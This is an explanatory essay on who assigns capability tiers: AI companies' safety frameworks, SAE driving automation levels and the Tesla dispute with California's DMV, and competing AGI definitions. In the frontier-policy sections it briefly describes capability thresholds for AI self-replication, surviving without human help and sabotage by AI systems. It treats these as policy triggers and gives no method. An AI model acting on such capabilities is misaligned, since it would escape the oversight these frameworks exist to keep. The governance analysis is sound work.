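# Who Decides Which Capability Tier an AI System Has Reached

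## Capability tiers and the duties attached to them

In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI announced on September 1 that its AI model Astra had reached "Critical", the highest tier of cybersecurity capability on the company's own scale. OpenAI's rules require it to guard against severe harm from a model at this tier even during development, whether or not it plans a release.

A capability tier is a named level on a scale that sorts AI systems by what they can do, or by what their makers intend them to do. AI companies have written such scales for their own most powerful models, engineers have written one for automated driving, and researchers have written several for how close machines have come to general human ability. A tier only describes a system until a company policy, a contract or a law attaches requirements to it, such as stronger protection against theft or a delayed release. Whoever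 assigns the tier then also decides which requirements apply.

### The terms on one example

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy behind the Astra announcement, has two tiers, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research.

The capability threshold is the stated condition a system must meet to reach a tier. For the High tier in biology and chemistry, the model must be able to give people with only a basic technical background meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 provided.

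An evaluation is a test or study that produces evidence about what the model can do. OpenAI's biology evaluations test whether a model can supply sensitive information at five stages of making a weapon, including how to troubleshoot the laboratory work. A high score on these evaluations is not enough to meet the threshold. Testers can't give novices the model and wait to see whether they produce a weapon, so they measure a substitute, and somebody then has to judge how closely it approximates the real experiment.

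A determination is the official decision that a system has or has not reached a threshold. OpenAI sets warning scores for its automated tests in advance, but a model that exceeds one of these scores does not automatically move into the tier. The company can order deeper study first, and it bases the decision on "holistic judgment", which takes into account factors such as doubts about how sound a test was. A determination also need not be a yes or no. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) records an earlier determination about Astra, made on August 6, that the company could not rule out the Critical tier.

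Finally, a tier-triggered duty is whatever a developer must do, or stop doing, because a system has reached a tier. If a model is High in biology, OpenAI must have security controls against its theft, and must have safeguards against misuse in place before releasing it outside the company. The 2025 text is stricter for Critical, requiring OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be good enough.

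People often confuse these terms, which does some harm. Two experts can agree on every test result but disagree about the determination, or agree on the determination but disagree about what the company now has to do. Even at the top tier, OpenAI may release a model once it judges that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and it released Astra on September 3, as its *Safety overview* (2026) describes.

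### Three families of scale

| Scale | What it sorts | Who assigns the level | What follows from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety levels (Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, OpenAI's High and Critical, Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels) | Frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, by the severe harm they could cause or help someone cause | The company that built the model | Safeguards, security against theft, sometimes a delay in release or training |
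| Taxonomies of artificial general intelligence (AGI) | AI systems, by how well and how broadly they perform compared with people | No settled authority | Usually nothing, unless a contract or policy attaches a consequence |
| Driving automation levels 0 to 5 | Driving features, by how much of the driving the maker designed them to do | The manufacturer | A division of work between driver and system, plus legal duties where a law refers to the levels |

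The three families measure different kinds of things. A driving level records what the designers intended the system to do, so a car does not reach a higher level by driving well. AGI taxonomies describe performance and mostly leave others to decide what should follow from it. Only the company safety levels included duties from the start.

Even within that last family, companies define their tiers differently, so "top tier" means little without knowing whose scale it is. OpenAI classifies a model as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended software without human help. The same model would presumably reach the only cybersecurity level in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which applies to models that give enough help with high-impact attacks to add to the expected harm "at severe scale". It would reach no cybersecurity threshold at Anthropic, the company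 that makes the Claude models, because Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has none. The thresholds in that policy concern chemical and biological weapons (two of them), sabotage by AI systems in sensitive positions, and the automation of research.

Companies also change the number of tiers. OpenAI dropped the "low" and "medium" levels from its scale in 2025 because they played no part in how it ran the policy. In April 2026, Google added Tracked Capability Levels, which sit below its Critical Capability Levels and cover harm that would be "significant" but not severe.

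### If-then commitments

All the company scales follow the same reasoning. If a model has capability X, then protections Y must be in place, and the developer will delay if they are not ready. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy that links capability thresholds to safeguards in this way. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explained it to outsiders in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024).

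Karnofsky's worked example starts from a "tripwire capability", the ability to coach a malicious person through building and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. This person went to college and has perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. A model crosses the tripwire if its advice gives that person a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10 percent. The developer may then offer the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice from it, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A developer that can't meet both duties should not release the model, or even keep it.

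Commitments tied to a tripwire are attractive for political reasons as much as technical ones. Someone who expects dangerous models next year and someone who never expects them can sign the same commitment, since the second person thinks it will require little beyond some testing. A company can also work out what to build and by when, because its security team can work backwards from the date it expects a model to reach the tripwire.

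The weak point of an if-then commitment is determining whether a model has reached the tripwire, the capability that triggers the duties. Karnofsky grants that it will probably never be possible to fully rule out that a given model has the capability. Most tests in use are easier than the real task, so a poor result is reassuring, but a good result doesn't show that the model could do the real one. One partial remedy is a buffer, where the duties begin once tests suggest the model is close to the tripwire, though somebody still has to decide what counts as close.

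Karnofsky also wrote in the Carnegie Endowment primer that voluntary promises would not be enough, and that long-run success depends on qualified outside auditors and on regulation stricter than companies would choose for themselves. The voluntary policies spread first. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with such policies, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA.

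### The biosafety model

Anthropic was the first of the twelve. On September 19, 2023, it published version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023), built around AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. The company modelled these "loosely" on biosafety levels, the US government's standards for handling dangerous biological material, which require stricter containment for more dangerous agents.

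ASL-1 was for systems that plainly pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a program that only plays chess. ASL-2 covered models that showed early signs of dangerous abilities, but these were too unreliable to be of practical use to an attacker. Anthropic placed Claude 2 at this level. A model would reach ASL-3 if access to it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Each level came with measures for storing and deploying the model. Anthropic would pause if its ability to build models grew faster than its ability to protect them.

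Anthropic saw from the start that the analogy with biosafety levels was imperfect, because the highest biosafety levels apply to particular pathogens that people have already studied, while the higher ASLs were for systems nobody had built. The company described this as "building the airplane while flying it". It therefore left ASL-4 undefined and promised to define it before training an ASL-3 model. In March 2025 it dropped the general practice of defining one level ahead, explaining that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels", which is a fairly deep objection to the whole system of tiers it had created.

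The meaning of "ASL" has also changed. In 2023 it mainly meant a set of protections, but it was also used loosely for a model that needed them. Since October 2024 Anthropic has used terms such as "ASL-3" only for the protections. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the third version of the policy, from February 2026, no longer sets out escalating tiers of required measures for future models. Anthropic found fixed lists of controls "overly rigid" for capabilities that do not exist yet, and now asks what argument a developer should be able to make that the risk is low. The "if" part of the policy remains as a set of thresholds, but for future models the "then" part is now mostly an argument that someone has to find convincing.

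A second difference from biology, which has had less attention, is who does the classifying. In an American laboratory working with modified genetic material, the scientist in charge, known as the principal investigator, classifies the work first. The University of Portland's *Conducting Research* calls this an "initial determination" of the biosafety level. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) requires the investigator to propose containment levels and submit the research protocol to an Institutional Biosafety Committee, which reviews it and can approve it. Some classes of experiment also need NIH approval. Where the guidelines call for case-by-case review, or don't cover an experiment, the investigator must petition the NIH to set the containment, under clauses that the University of South Carolina reprints in *Principal Investigator Responsibilities*.

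The committee is not fully independent, because it belongs to the same institution as the scientist, and an institution has its own reasons to want research to go ahead. But the investigator cannot approve the proposal alone, and the institution must register its committee with the NIH and update the registration every year. Compliance is also a condition of NIH grants and would remain one under a new policy the agency is preparing, according to NIH's *Draft Policy Table of Changes* (2026). NIH released the draft policy on August 19, 2026, according to its *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page, and the policy will replace the current guidelines once it is final.

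Anthropic adopted the system of tiers and the principle that each higher tier requires stricter precautions. It had no equivalent of the agency that oversees the committee, because in 2023 no outside body oversaw AI companies in that way.

### Four roles

The phrase "reaching a tier" covers several jobs, which the laboratory comparison helps separate. Somebody writes the scale, including the wording of the thresholds and the duties, somebody tests the system, and somebody decides which tier it has reached. Somebody may also have the power to overrule that decision. In the biology case, the NIH writes the rules, the investigator supplies the facts and proposes a level, and the committee decides, except in unusual cases, which the NIH decides itself.

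Writing the scale is the easiest of the four to overlook, but it can determine the outcome before any test begins. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, a model counted as ASL-3 if it succeeded at 50 percent of a listed set of self-replication tasks. In October 2024 the company turned that threshold into a "checkpoint", which prompts further study but no longer triggers stronger safeguards by itself, because it had concluded that such abilities did not warrant them. That conclusion may well have been correct, but the same score would have carried different duties in September and in November. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI also said it would revise its framework, less than two weeks after first concluding that one of its models might be Critical.

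OpenAI holds all four roles itself. It wrote the Preparedness Framework and can amend it. Its staff develop or adopt the evaluations and run them, and the company brings in outside testers when it decides that a release warrants it and suitable ones are available. An internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the results and determines whether the model has crossed a threshold. The chief executive or their delegate makes the final decisions on safeguards and release. OpenAI's board of directors can reverse a decision.

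A legal duty may leave this arrangement in place by requiring a company to follow a scale that the company wrote. Williams and Freund say that California's, New York's and the European Union's rules for frontier AI drew on the companies' frameworks. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document to show how it meets the Californian and European requirements, but it kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

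The other two large developers differ in detail. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the "ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is adequate, and the board approves changes to the policy. At Google, "the appropriate governance function" decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, but the company's framework does not identify who belongs to it.

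## Driving automation levels, which the manufacturer assigns

Car manufacturers classify their own products, as OpenAI does, but they use a scale written by SAE International, an association of engineers. SAE first published the scale in January 2014 as standard J3016. California's regulations cite the 2021 edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*.

California uses a car's level to decide whether a company needs a permit to put the car on the road. The standard itself imposes no requirements, and a level does not indicate whether a car is safe.

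### The six levels

The levels divide up the dynamic driving task, which is everything a driver does from moment to moment in traffic: steering, controlling speed, watching the road, reacting to what appears on it, planning manoeuvres and signalling. The task excludes choosing a destination or route.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and reacting | Fallback | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
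| 0, no automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1, driver assistance | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 2, partial | System | Driver supervises | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 3, conditional | System | System | A person who must be ready to take over | Limited conditions |
| 4, high | System | System | System | Limited conditions |
| 5, full | System | System | System | Wherever a typical driver could reasonably drive |

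The fallback is the response when something on the car fails or the car reaches conditions it wasn't designed for. At Level 3 the system asks a person to take over, so that person has to stay awake. At Level 4 the car must bring itself to a safe stop, for instance by pulling onto the shoulder and turning on its hazard lights, so the person in the driver's seat may sleep.

The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which the maker designed a feature to work, such as certain road types, speeds, weather or a mapped area. Because these conditions vary, a higher level need not mean a better machine. Airport shuttles on enclosed courses have operated at Level 4 for decades, since they need no driver and encounter little that is unexpected. Designing a Level 3 car to drive in rain and mixed traffic is much harder. SAE uses the numbers to name different divisions of work between person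 and machine, not to rank them.

SAE International rejects fractional and qualified levels because they make it unclear who is responsible for what. Suppliers and carmakers still advertise "Level 2+" systems, usually meaning that the car can steer hands-free or follow a navigation route while a driver supervises. A "Level 2+" car is a Level 2 car with Level 2 duties, but the plus sign lets the seller hint at something more without taking on any Level 3 obligations.

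Levels also apply to individual features, not to whole cars. The same car can have Level 1 cruise control, a Level 2 highway assistant and Level 4 valet parking, all running on much the same hardware.

### Why design intent decides

Under section 8.2 of the SAE standard, levels are "assigned, rather than measured". SAE's reason is that nobody can specify a set of tests that would conclusively establish a feature's level. For example, a car might drive a thousand miles without help even though its designers assumed that someone would be watching. The level expresses what the manufacturer designed the feature to do, and the manufacturer normally assigns it based on its knowledge of the feature's design, development and testing.

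Poor performance does not automatically change a feature's level. A Level 5 feature that encounters a road it can't handle stays at Level 5. The level depends on the "production design intent", meaning the role the human will have in the finished product. SAE International therefore calls it "incorrect" to classify a Level 4 prototype as Level 2 just because a person at the wheel has to supervise it during testing.

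The intent behind a design is a fact that outsiders can partly check, so a manufacturer isn't free to claim any level it likes. In SAE's own example, a feature that occasionally relies on a remote person for the fallback is Level 3, not Level 4. However, SAE doesn't appoint anyone to check the levels that manufacturers assign.

### Two identical cars

Suppose two companies put cars with the same sensors and software on the road in California. Both cars can cross a city without help on most days, make a dangerous mistake about once a week, and have a person in the driver's seat to correct it. Company A sells its car as Level 2 because it intends the finished product to always have an attentive driver. Company B presents its car as Level 4 because it plans to remove the driver once the software is good enough.

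| | Company A, Level 2 | Company B, Level 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Permit | None for the automation | A state permit before the car drives itself on any public road |
| Person in the driver's seat | Any customer with a licence | During testing, a driver who works for the company or whom it has authorised |
| Crash reports to the state | None under the autonomous vehicle rules | All crashes on public roads, even under manual control |
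| Traffic violations | The driver answers for them | Police can send a notice of noncompliance to the company |
| Liability for a crash | Starts with the driver, who should have been watching | Moves towards the company once nobody has to watch |

The rules on permits and police notices come from the *Order to Adopt*, the text of the 2026 regulations from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The duty to report every crash is the one Tesla would have faced in 2022, according to Claims Journal's *California DMV Reviewing Approach to Regulating Tesla's Public Self-Driving Test* (2022). Companies testing autonomous cars also used to report every "disengagement", when the automation switched off or a driver took over. The 2026 rules replaced this with a narrower duty to report takeovers after a system failure, because the old reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights", according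 to the DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*.

The table simplifies liability, which American courts decide case by case. A Level 2 label does not always protect the manufacturer. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla partly responsible for a fatal 2019 crash involving Autopilot, its Level 2 system. Company A can still argue that the driver should have been watching, but Company B can't make that argument once it removes the driver.

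The two cars are equally dangerous, but the one subject to fewer duties has the untrained driver. Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks the two labels call for different evidence. In *Is Tesla Full Self Driving Level 2, or Level 4?* (2021), he wrote that a company testing a Level 4 feature can rely on a skilled safety driver, whereas a Level 2 product has to be acceptably safe with ordinary drivers who become complacent.

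### Tesla's letters to California

Tesla was in roughly Company A's position from October 2020, when it began giving an unfinished "beta" version of its Full Self-Driving software to a limited number of employees and customers. The software was meant to drive on city streets while the person at the wheel supervised. The DMV asked Tesla what kind of system the software was.

In a letter dated November 20, 2020, Tesla listed things the software could not recognise or respond to, including road debris, emergency vehicles, construction zones, bad weather and unmapped roads. In a December letter, it wrote that even the full release "will continue to be an SAE Level 2" feature, as Axios reported in *Tesla says "Full Self-Driving" software doesn't actually make cars autonomous* (2021). The DMV had asked which limitations would remain in the final public version, and according to EV Pulse, Tesla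 replied that it expected the functionality "to remain largely unchanged".

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, described the product differently in public. In January 2021 he told investors he was "highly confident" that the car would drive itself more reliably than a human within the year. In March, DMV staff spoke to Tesla representatives, including an engineer who worked on Autopilot. The DMV's memo of the call, quoted in The Business Standard's *Tesla tells regulator that full self-driving cars may not be achieved*, records that a tweet by Musk "does not match engineering reality" and that Tesla "is at Level 2 currently". The memo described what the car could do at the time, which does not decide the level under section 8.2.

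### The argument that the beta was Level 4

In September 2021, Koopman and William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, argued against Tesla's classification in JURIST's *Do Tesla FSD Beta Releases Violate Public Road Testing Regulations?* They compared the definition of Level 4, phrase by phrase, with Tesla's website, which described a system "designed to be able to conduct short and long distance trips" with no action by the person in the driver's seat. They took the word "designed" as evidence of Tesla's intent. They argued that a system conducting whole trips performs the entire driving task on a sustained basis, and that "no action required" meant it also handled the fallback without anyone intervening. Tesla promised this in "almost all circumstances", which they read as implying a limited design domain and therefore Level 4 rather than Level 5.

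A supervising driver doesn't change the level of a prototype, so having customers at the wheel didn't affect the feature's level. If Tesla eventually expected users to handle the fallback, the feature would be Level 3, which California also regulates as autonomous.

Widen and Koopman also thought that Tesla had chosen its words carefully. The November letter covered current capabilities but not design intent. The December letter referred to a "final release", which Tesla could put off forever by keeping the software in beta. They found no unambiguous statement that the beta itself was Level 2.

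Tesla had a permit to test autonomous vehicles with a driver, but only its employees, contractors and other designees could do the testing, and a designee drives the manufacturer's car, not their own. By then, about 2,000 customers were reportedly using the beta. On this reading, they were not testing, so Tesla had deployed autonomous vehicles to the public and needed a deployment permit, for which it had apparently never applied.

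Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who specialises in automated driving, reached a similar conclusion that December. In *California's AV Testing Rules Apply to Tesla's "FSD"* (2021), he argued that the state's testing rules necessarily cover unfinished automated systems that still use human drivers for safety. He had made the same argument against Uber in 2016.

Tesla could avoid all this by denying that it intended to build a Level 4 feature. But as Widen and Koopman pointed out, that would mean it had misled the customers who paid for "Full Self-Driving".

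### The best reply

The best reply to Widen and Koopman relies on the same section of the standard. If the finished product determines the level of a prototype, then a statement about the final release also covers the beta. The DMV had asked about the final release, and Tesla answered that it would have largely the same functions and would be Level 2.

The sentence on the website is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Tesla added that unsupervised use would depend on reliability "far in excess of human drivers" and on regulatory approval. A company can hope that its cars will eventually drive themselves without designing its current feature to do so. Levels apply to individual features, so a later unsupervised version could be a new feature with its own level. If a stated ambition could determine the level, any driver-assistance system might become Level 4 once its maker announced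 one.

Whether the reply works depends on what counts as the feature. For the city-streets software that Tesla described to the DMV, the reply seems good to me on paper. It is much less convincing for the Full Self-Driving package that customers bought, because Tesla sold the package on the expectation that updates would eventually make the same car drive itself. Steven Shladover, a research engineer in the Berkeley group that advised the DMV, said Tesla had made its "design intent" of autonomous driving clear, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The DMV said it would investigate Tesla over self-driving claims. Then, crickets* (2022). SAE's standard gives little guidance on when a software update turns one feature into another.

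### What the DMV did

The DMV initially accepted Level 2, partly for reasons the standard rules out. In January 2022 its director, Steve Gordon, told state senator Lena Gonzalez that the software fell outside the autonomous vehicle rules because it required a human operator. He also cited a November 2020 demonstration in which the car "could not safely complete the entire task of driving". Tesla North's *California DMV to 'Revisit' Tesla Full Self-Driving Beta Regulation* (2022) quotes this finding.

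A prototype is not Level 2 just because a driver supervises it or because it performs poorly. Other companies could have claimed exemption on the same grounds, but Waymo, which now runs driverless taxis, and several competitors used professionally trained test drivers and reported their crashes and disengagements. Gordon did say that the DMV would revisit its position, citing videos of dangerous use, federal investigations and the opinions of other experts.

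The California DMV began investigating Tesla's marketing in May 2021 and filed formal accusations in November 2023. On December 16, 2025, it adopted an administrative law judge's finding that "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading names for driver assistance (*DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. The DMV permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension would begin.

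Tesla had already renamed the other product "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". By February 17, 2026, it had stopped using "Autopilot" in its marketing in California and avoided suspension, according to the DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026).

The DMV's case relied on the same website sentence that Widen and Koopman had used. Widen and Koopman read it as evidence of what Tesla intended to build, which would have made the software Level 4, but the DMV treated it as a false claim about cars that could not operate autonomously. As a result, Tesla had to change its wording but did not have to get a deployment permit or publish its crash reports.

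Tesla disputes even the finding on wording. In February 2026 it asked a Los Angeles court to overturn the order, arguing that nobody could buy or use the features without seeing "clear and repeated statements" that they do not make the car autonomous. It also objected that the DMV had presented no consumer witnesses, as KFI AM 640 reported in *Tesla Sues California DMV Over Self-Driving Ad Dispute* (2026). Months earlier, in *"Self-Driving" Means Self-Driving*, Smith (2025) had argued that Tesla shares the industry's understanding of the term "self-driving". The paper documents a broad consensus that the term correctly refers only to systems whose users need not pay attention.

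Customers have had less success than the DMV so far. On October 16, 2026, a federal appeals court threw out an order that had let California owners pursue class actions over Tesla's self-driving claims, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). The drivers have asked the full court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*. The dispute is over whether they can sue as a group, and it will not decide the software's level.

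### Cars without a steering wheel

By the second half of 2026, Tesla was also working on cars that no passenger could supervise. Curry (2026) reported in *Elon Musk's Driverless Cybercab Finally Hits Public Roads* that Tesla was testing the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, in Austin. In August, Nevada's regulator allowed Tesla 10 robotaxis in Las Vegas, though the company had asked for up to 5,000. The regulator also capped their speed at 45 miles per hour and barred airport pickups, according to Popa (2026) in *Tesla asked Nevada for 5,000 Vegas robotaxis and got 10*.

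In September Tesla began looking for companies to buy fleets of Cybercabs. Owners of cars with Full Self-Driving were still waiting for the passive income Tesla had promised them for years (Dow, 2026, *Tesla opens search for Cybercab fleet sales*). In October Tesla suggested that customers might get Cybercabs by the end of the year, but buyers would not be able to use them, according to *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel* (Dow, 2026).

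A car without a steering wheel can't have a Level 2 driver on board, which removes much of the old argument. Remote staff could still affect the car's level, because a car that relies on them for the fallback would be Level 3.

Waymo, Tesla's main rival, has called the idea of evolving driver assistance into full self-driving a "false summit", as Lambert (2026) reported in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*. This criticism nonetheless supports the classification that Tesla gave the DMV. If the supervised software is not an early stage of a driverless system, there is less reason to call it an unfinished Level 4 feature.

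### Who can overrule the manufacturer

The US government has mostly left the level to the manufacturer. In September 2016 the Department of Transportation issued a policy that made manufacturers responsible for determining their systems' levels under SAE's definitions. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, would review their decisions and "advise them" if it disagreed, according to Mobility Engineering's *U.S. DoT Chooses SAE J3016 for Vehicle-Autonomy Policy Guidance*. The policy was only guidance and did not let NHTSA reclassify a system. NHTSA can order a recall when a car at any level has a safety defect, but a recall does not bring the car under a state's permit rules for autonomous vehicles.

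California's 2026 regulations went further. Under the *Order to Adopt*, the DMV may use "any relevant information", such as manufacturer demonstrations, reports from other regulators and media sources, to determine whether a vehicle has Level 3, 4 or 5 features. In a repeat of the Tesla dispute, the DMV could therefore weigh a chief executive's reported promises against the company's letters. The rules also clarify that having a person monitor the car and handle the fallback does not affect whether it is an autonomous test vehicle, which removes one of the reasons Gordon gave in 2022.

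The new definition covers vehicles that are "capable or designed with the goal" of operating at these levels, so either capability or intent appears to be enough. But the same paragraph also describes an autonomous vehicle as one that is capable of operating without human control or monitoring, and a manufacturer could still argue that its unreliable prototype isn't. The DMV also isn't obliged to look for evidence, since it only "may" rely on it.

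Widen and Koopman (2022), in *Autonomous Vehicle Regulation & Trust*, propose rethinking the use of J3016 in law and distinguishing test platforms from production vehicles instead. A regulator would then ask whether the public is helping to test an unfinished system, which is probably easier to determine than what its maker ultimately intends.

In the United Kingdom, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives the decision to the Secretary of State for Transport and does not use SAE's levels. The minister can authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if its maker designed or adapted it with the intention that a feature would let it travel autonomously, and the Secretary of State is satisfied that it can do so safely and legally. A vehicle travels autonomously when no one is controlling it or monitoring it with a view to immediate intervention.

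Once a vehicle is authorised, a company takes legal responsibility for how it behaves, and the person in the driver's seat gains immunity from many driving offences while the self-driving feature is engaged. The Act also creates offences for marketing that could mislead people into thinking an unauthorised vehicle can drive itself. In 2025 the government set the second half of 2027 as its target for implementing the full scheme.

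Britain and the European Union use type approval, in which an authority must approve a new car model against technical rules before the manufacturer can sell it, whereas American manufacturers certify their own compliance. Germany's authority approved a Level 3 system from Mercedes-Benz in December 2021 under United Nations rules for automated lane keeping. Type approval is closer to how an American university handles biosafety, where the scientist proposes a containment level and a committee must approve it.

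The manufacturer still chooses which approval to seek. A British or German authority can refuse to treat a car as self-driving, but a company that wants lighter duties can seek approval for driver assistance only.

### What intent settles and what it leaves open

Design intent settles a car's level quickly when the manufacturer accepts the higher level. Company B takes on the duties of Level 4 with its first prototype, however badly it drives, and nobody has to wait for crash statistics. The person in the driver's seat can also know from the level, before the journey starts, whether they have to watch the road. They couldn't know this from a performance score, because even a very reliable car may have been designed for an attentive driver.

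A company can manipulate this method when the lower level is cheaper and it can describe its product in more than one way. The company holds most of the evidence about intent, such as product plans and design documents. It can describe current functions to a regulator and future ones to customers, keep a product in beta, or call the next update a new feature. It can do this without saying anything false about how the car drives today, so a road test would not expose the problem.

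California and the UK now consider capability as well, which makes this harder. But SAE chose intent because no set of tests can conclusively establish a level, and considering capability brings that problem back. AI companies' safety levels have the same problem. OpenAI did not have to intend Astra to be dangerous for the model to count as Critical, so the determination depends much more on the evaluations and on how the company interprets them.

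## AGI levels and who may declare that AGI has been reached

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is roughly an AI system that is at least as capable as a person at most tasks. Most definitions of AGI, unlike those of driving levels, depend on what the system can do, which should make a claim of AGI easier for outsiders to test. But they differ on which abilities count and how good the system has to be. Until April 2026, a lot of money depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI, because its contract with Microsoft, one of its largest shareholders, would end some of Microsoft's rights at that point.

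### The Charter, the grid and the score

OpenAI's Charter, its April 2018 mission statement, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It doesn't specify whether the humans are average workers or the best in each trade, or whether "most" is measured in jobs, hours or wages. OpenAI has also used a looser wording, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* quotes alongside the Charter.

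In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) proposed a graded scale partly inspired by SAE's levels of driving automation. They rate a system on two dimensions, performance and generality. Performance is how well the system does a task compared with adults who have the relevant skill, so they would compare its English writing only with that of people fluent in English. Generality is the range of tasks the system can do, and is either narrow or general.

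| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example, as of 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | Not applicable | Calculator | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
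| 4, Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | The chess computer Deep Blue | None |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | None |

A system's general rating is the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks. In 2023, ChatGPT wrote short essays at the Competent level but did worse at mathematics and getting facts right, so Morris and colleagues rated it "Emerging AGI" overall. A general rating requires the ability to learn new skills, but not to perform physical tasks.

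Autonomy has its own scale, from level 0 (a person does everything) to level 5 (a fully autonomous agent), with tool, consultant, collaborator and expert in between. Greater capability makes the higher levels possible, but designers and users choose which level to use. A company could therefore build an AGI and use it only as a tool. It is less clear that such a product would count as AGI under the Charter, which requires systems to be "highly autonomous".

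Morris and colleagues did not specify which tasks a benchmark for their grid should include or what share of them a system must pass, though they expected the share to be very high. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also objected in 2025 to treating generality as all or nothing, and proposed five levels of it for AI agents. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Google researchers proposed a taxonomy of the human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match, because they think a lack of empirical grounding still makes progress hard to communicate.

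Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, did set a pass mark. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and adapt tests that psychologists use on people. The tests cover ten abilities, each worth 10 percent:

- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- reasoning about new problems
- working memory
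- storing long-term memories
- retrieving long-term memories
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- speed

A score of 100 percent means AGI. In October 2025 the paper gave 27 percent to GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, and 57 percent to its 2025 successor, GPT-5. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but both models scored zero for storing long-term memories. Because all the abilities count equally, a model that scores zero on memory storage can reach 90 percent at most. The score doesn't measure economic value, so it can't show whether a system meets the Charter's definition.

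OpenAI showed its staff another scale in 2024, running from chatbots at Level 1 to AI that can do the work of an entire organisation at Level 5. Fortune (2024) pointed out that none of the five levels was labelled AGI.

### Three verdicts on GPT-4

People have applied all three definitions to GPT-4 or to products built on it. Under the Google DeepMind grid, the ChatGPT of 2023 was an AGI of the lowest grade. Hendrycks and colleagues put GPT-4 at 27 percent, far below AGI. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, used a test close to the Charter's in a March 2024 memo. He told staff that GPT-4 was not AGI, because people still did vastly more of the economy's work than it did.

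People can agree about what GPT-4 could do and still reach these different verdicts, even when they use the same definition. Morris and colleagues match the Charter's definition to their Exceptional level, which means beating 99 percent of skilled adults. Someone who reads "outperform humans" as beating the typical skilled worker would require only the Competent level, which is two levels lower.

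Whether newer models count as AGI still depends on the definition. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Of five families of definition, only those based on task performance supported the claim. Graded scales, psychological test batteries and measures of how efficiently a system learns did not, and economic definitions were inconclusive without evidence that AI was replacing labour. Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone, so other raters might disagree on individual verdicts.

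### The Microsoft clause

In July 2019 OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, which was investing in the company. Microsoft's commercial rights would not extend to AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when OpenAI had reached it. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the wording of this clause from that announcement to the clause's apparent end.

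| Terms | Who decided | What ended at AGI | Who gained from an early declaration | Who gained from a late one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | OpenAI's board | Microsoft's commercial rights to the technology | OpenAI | Microsoft |
| 2023 agreement, as reported | Not public, but subject to a profit test | The same rights | OpenAI, if it could meet the test | Microsoft |
| October 2025 | OpenAI, then an expert panel | Exclusivity, revenue share and research rights | Mostly OpenAI | Mostly Microsoft |
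| April 2026 | Nobody | Nothing | Neither | Neither |

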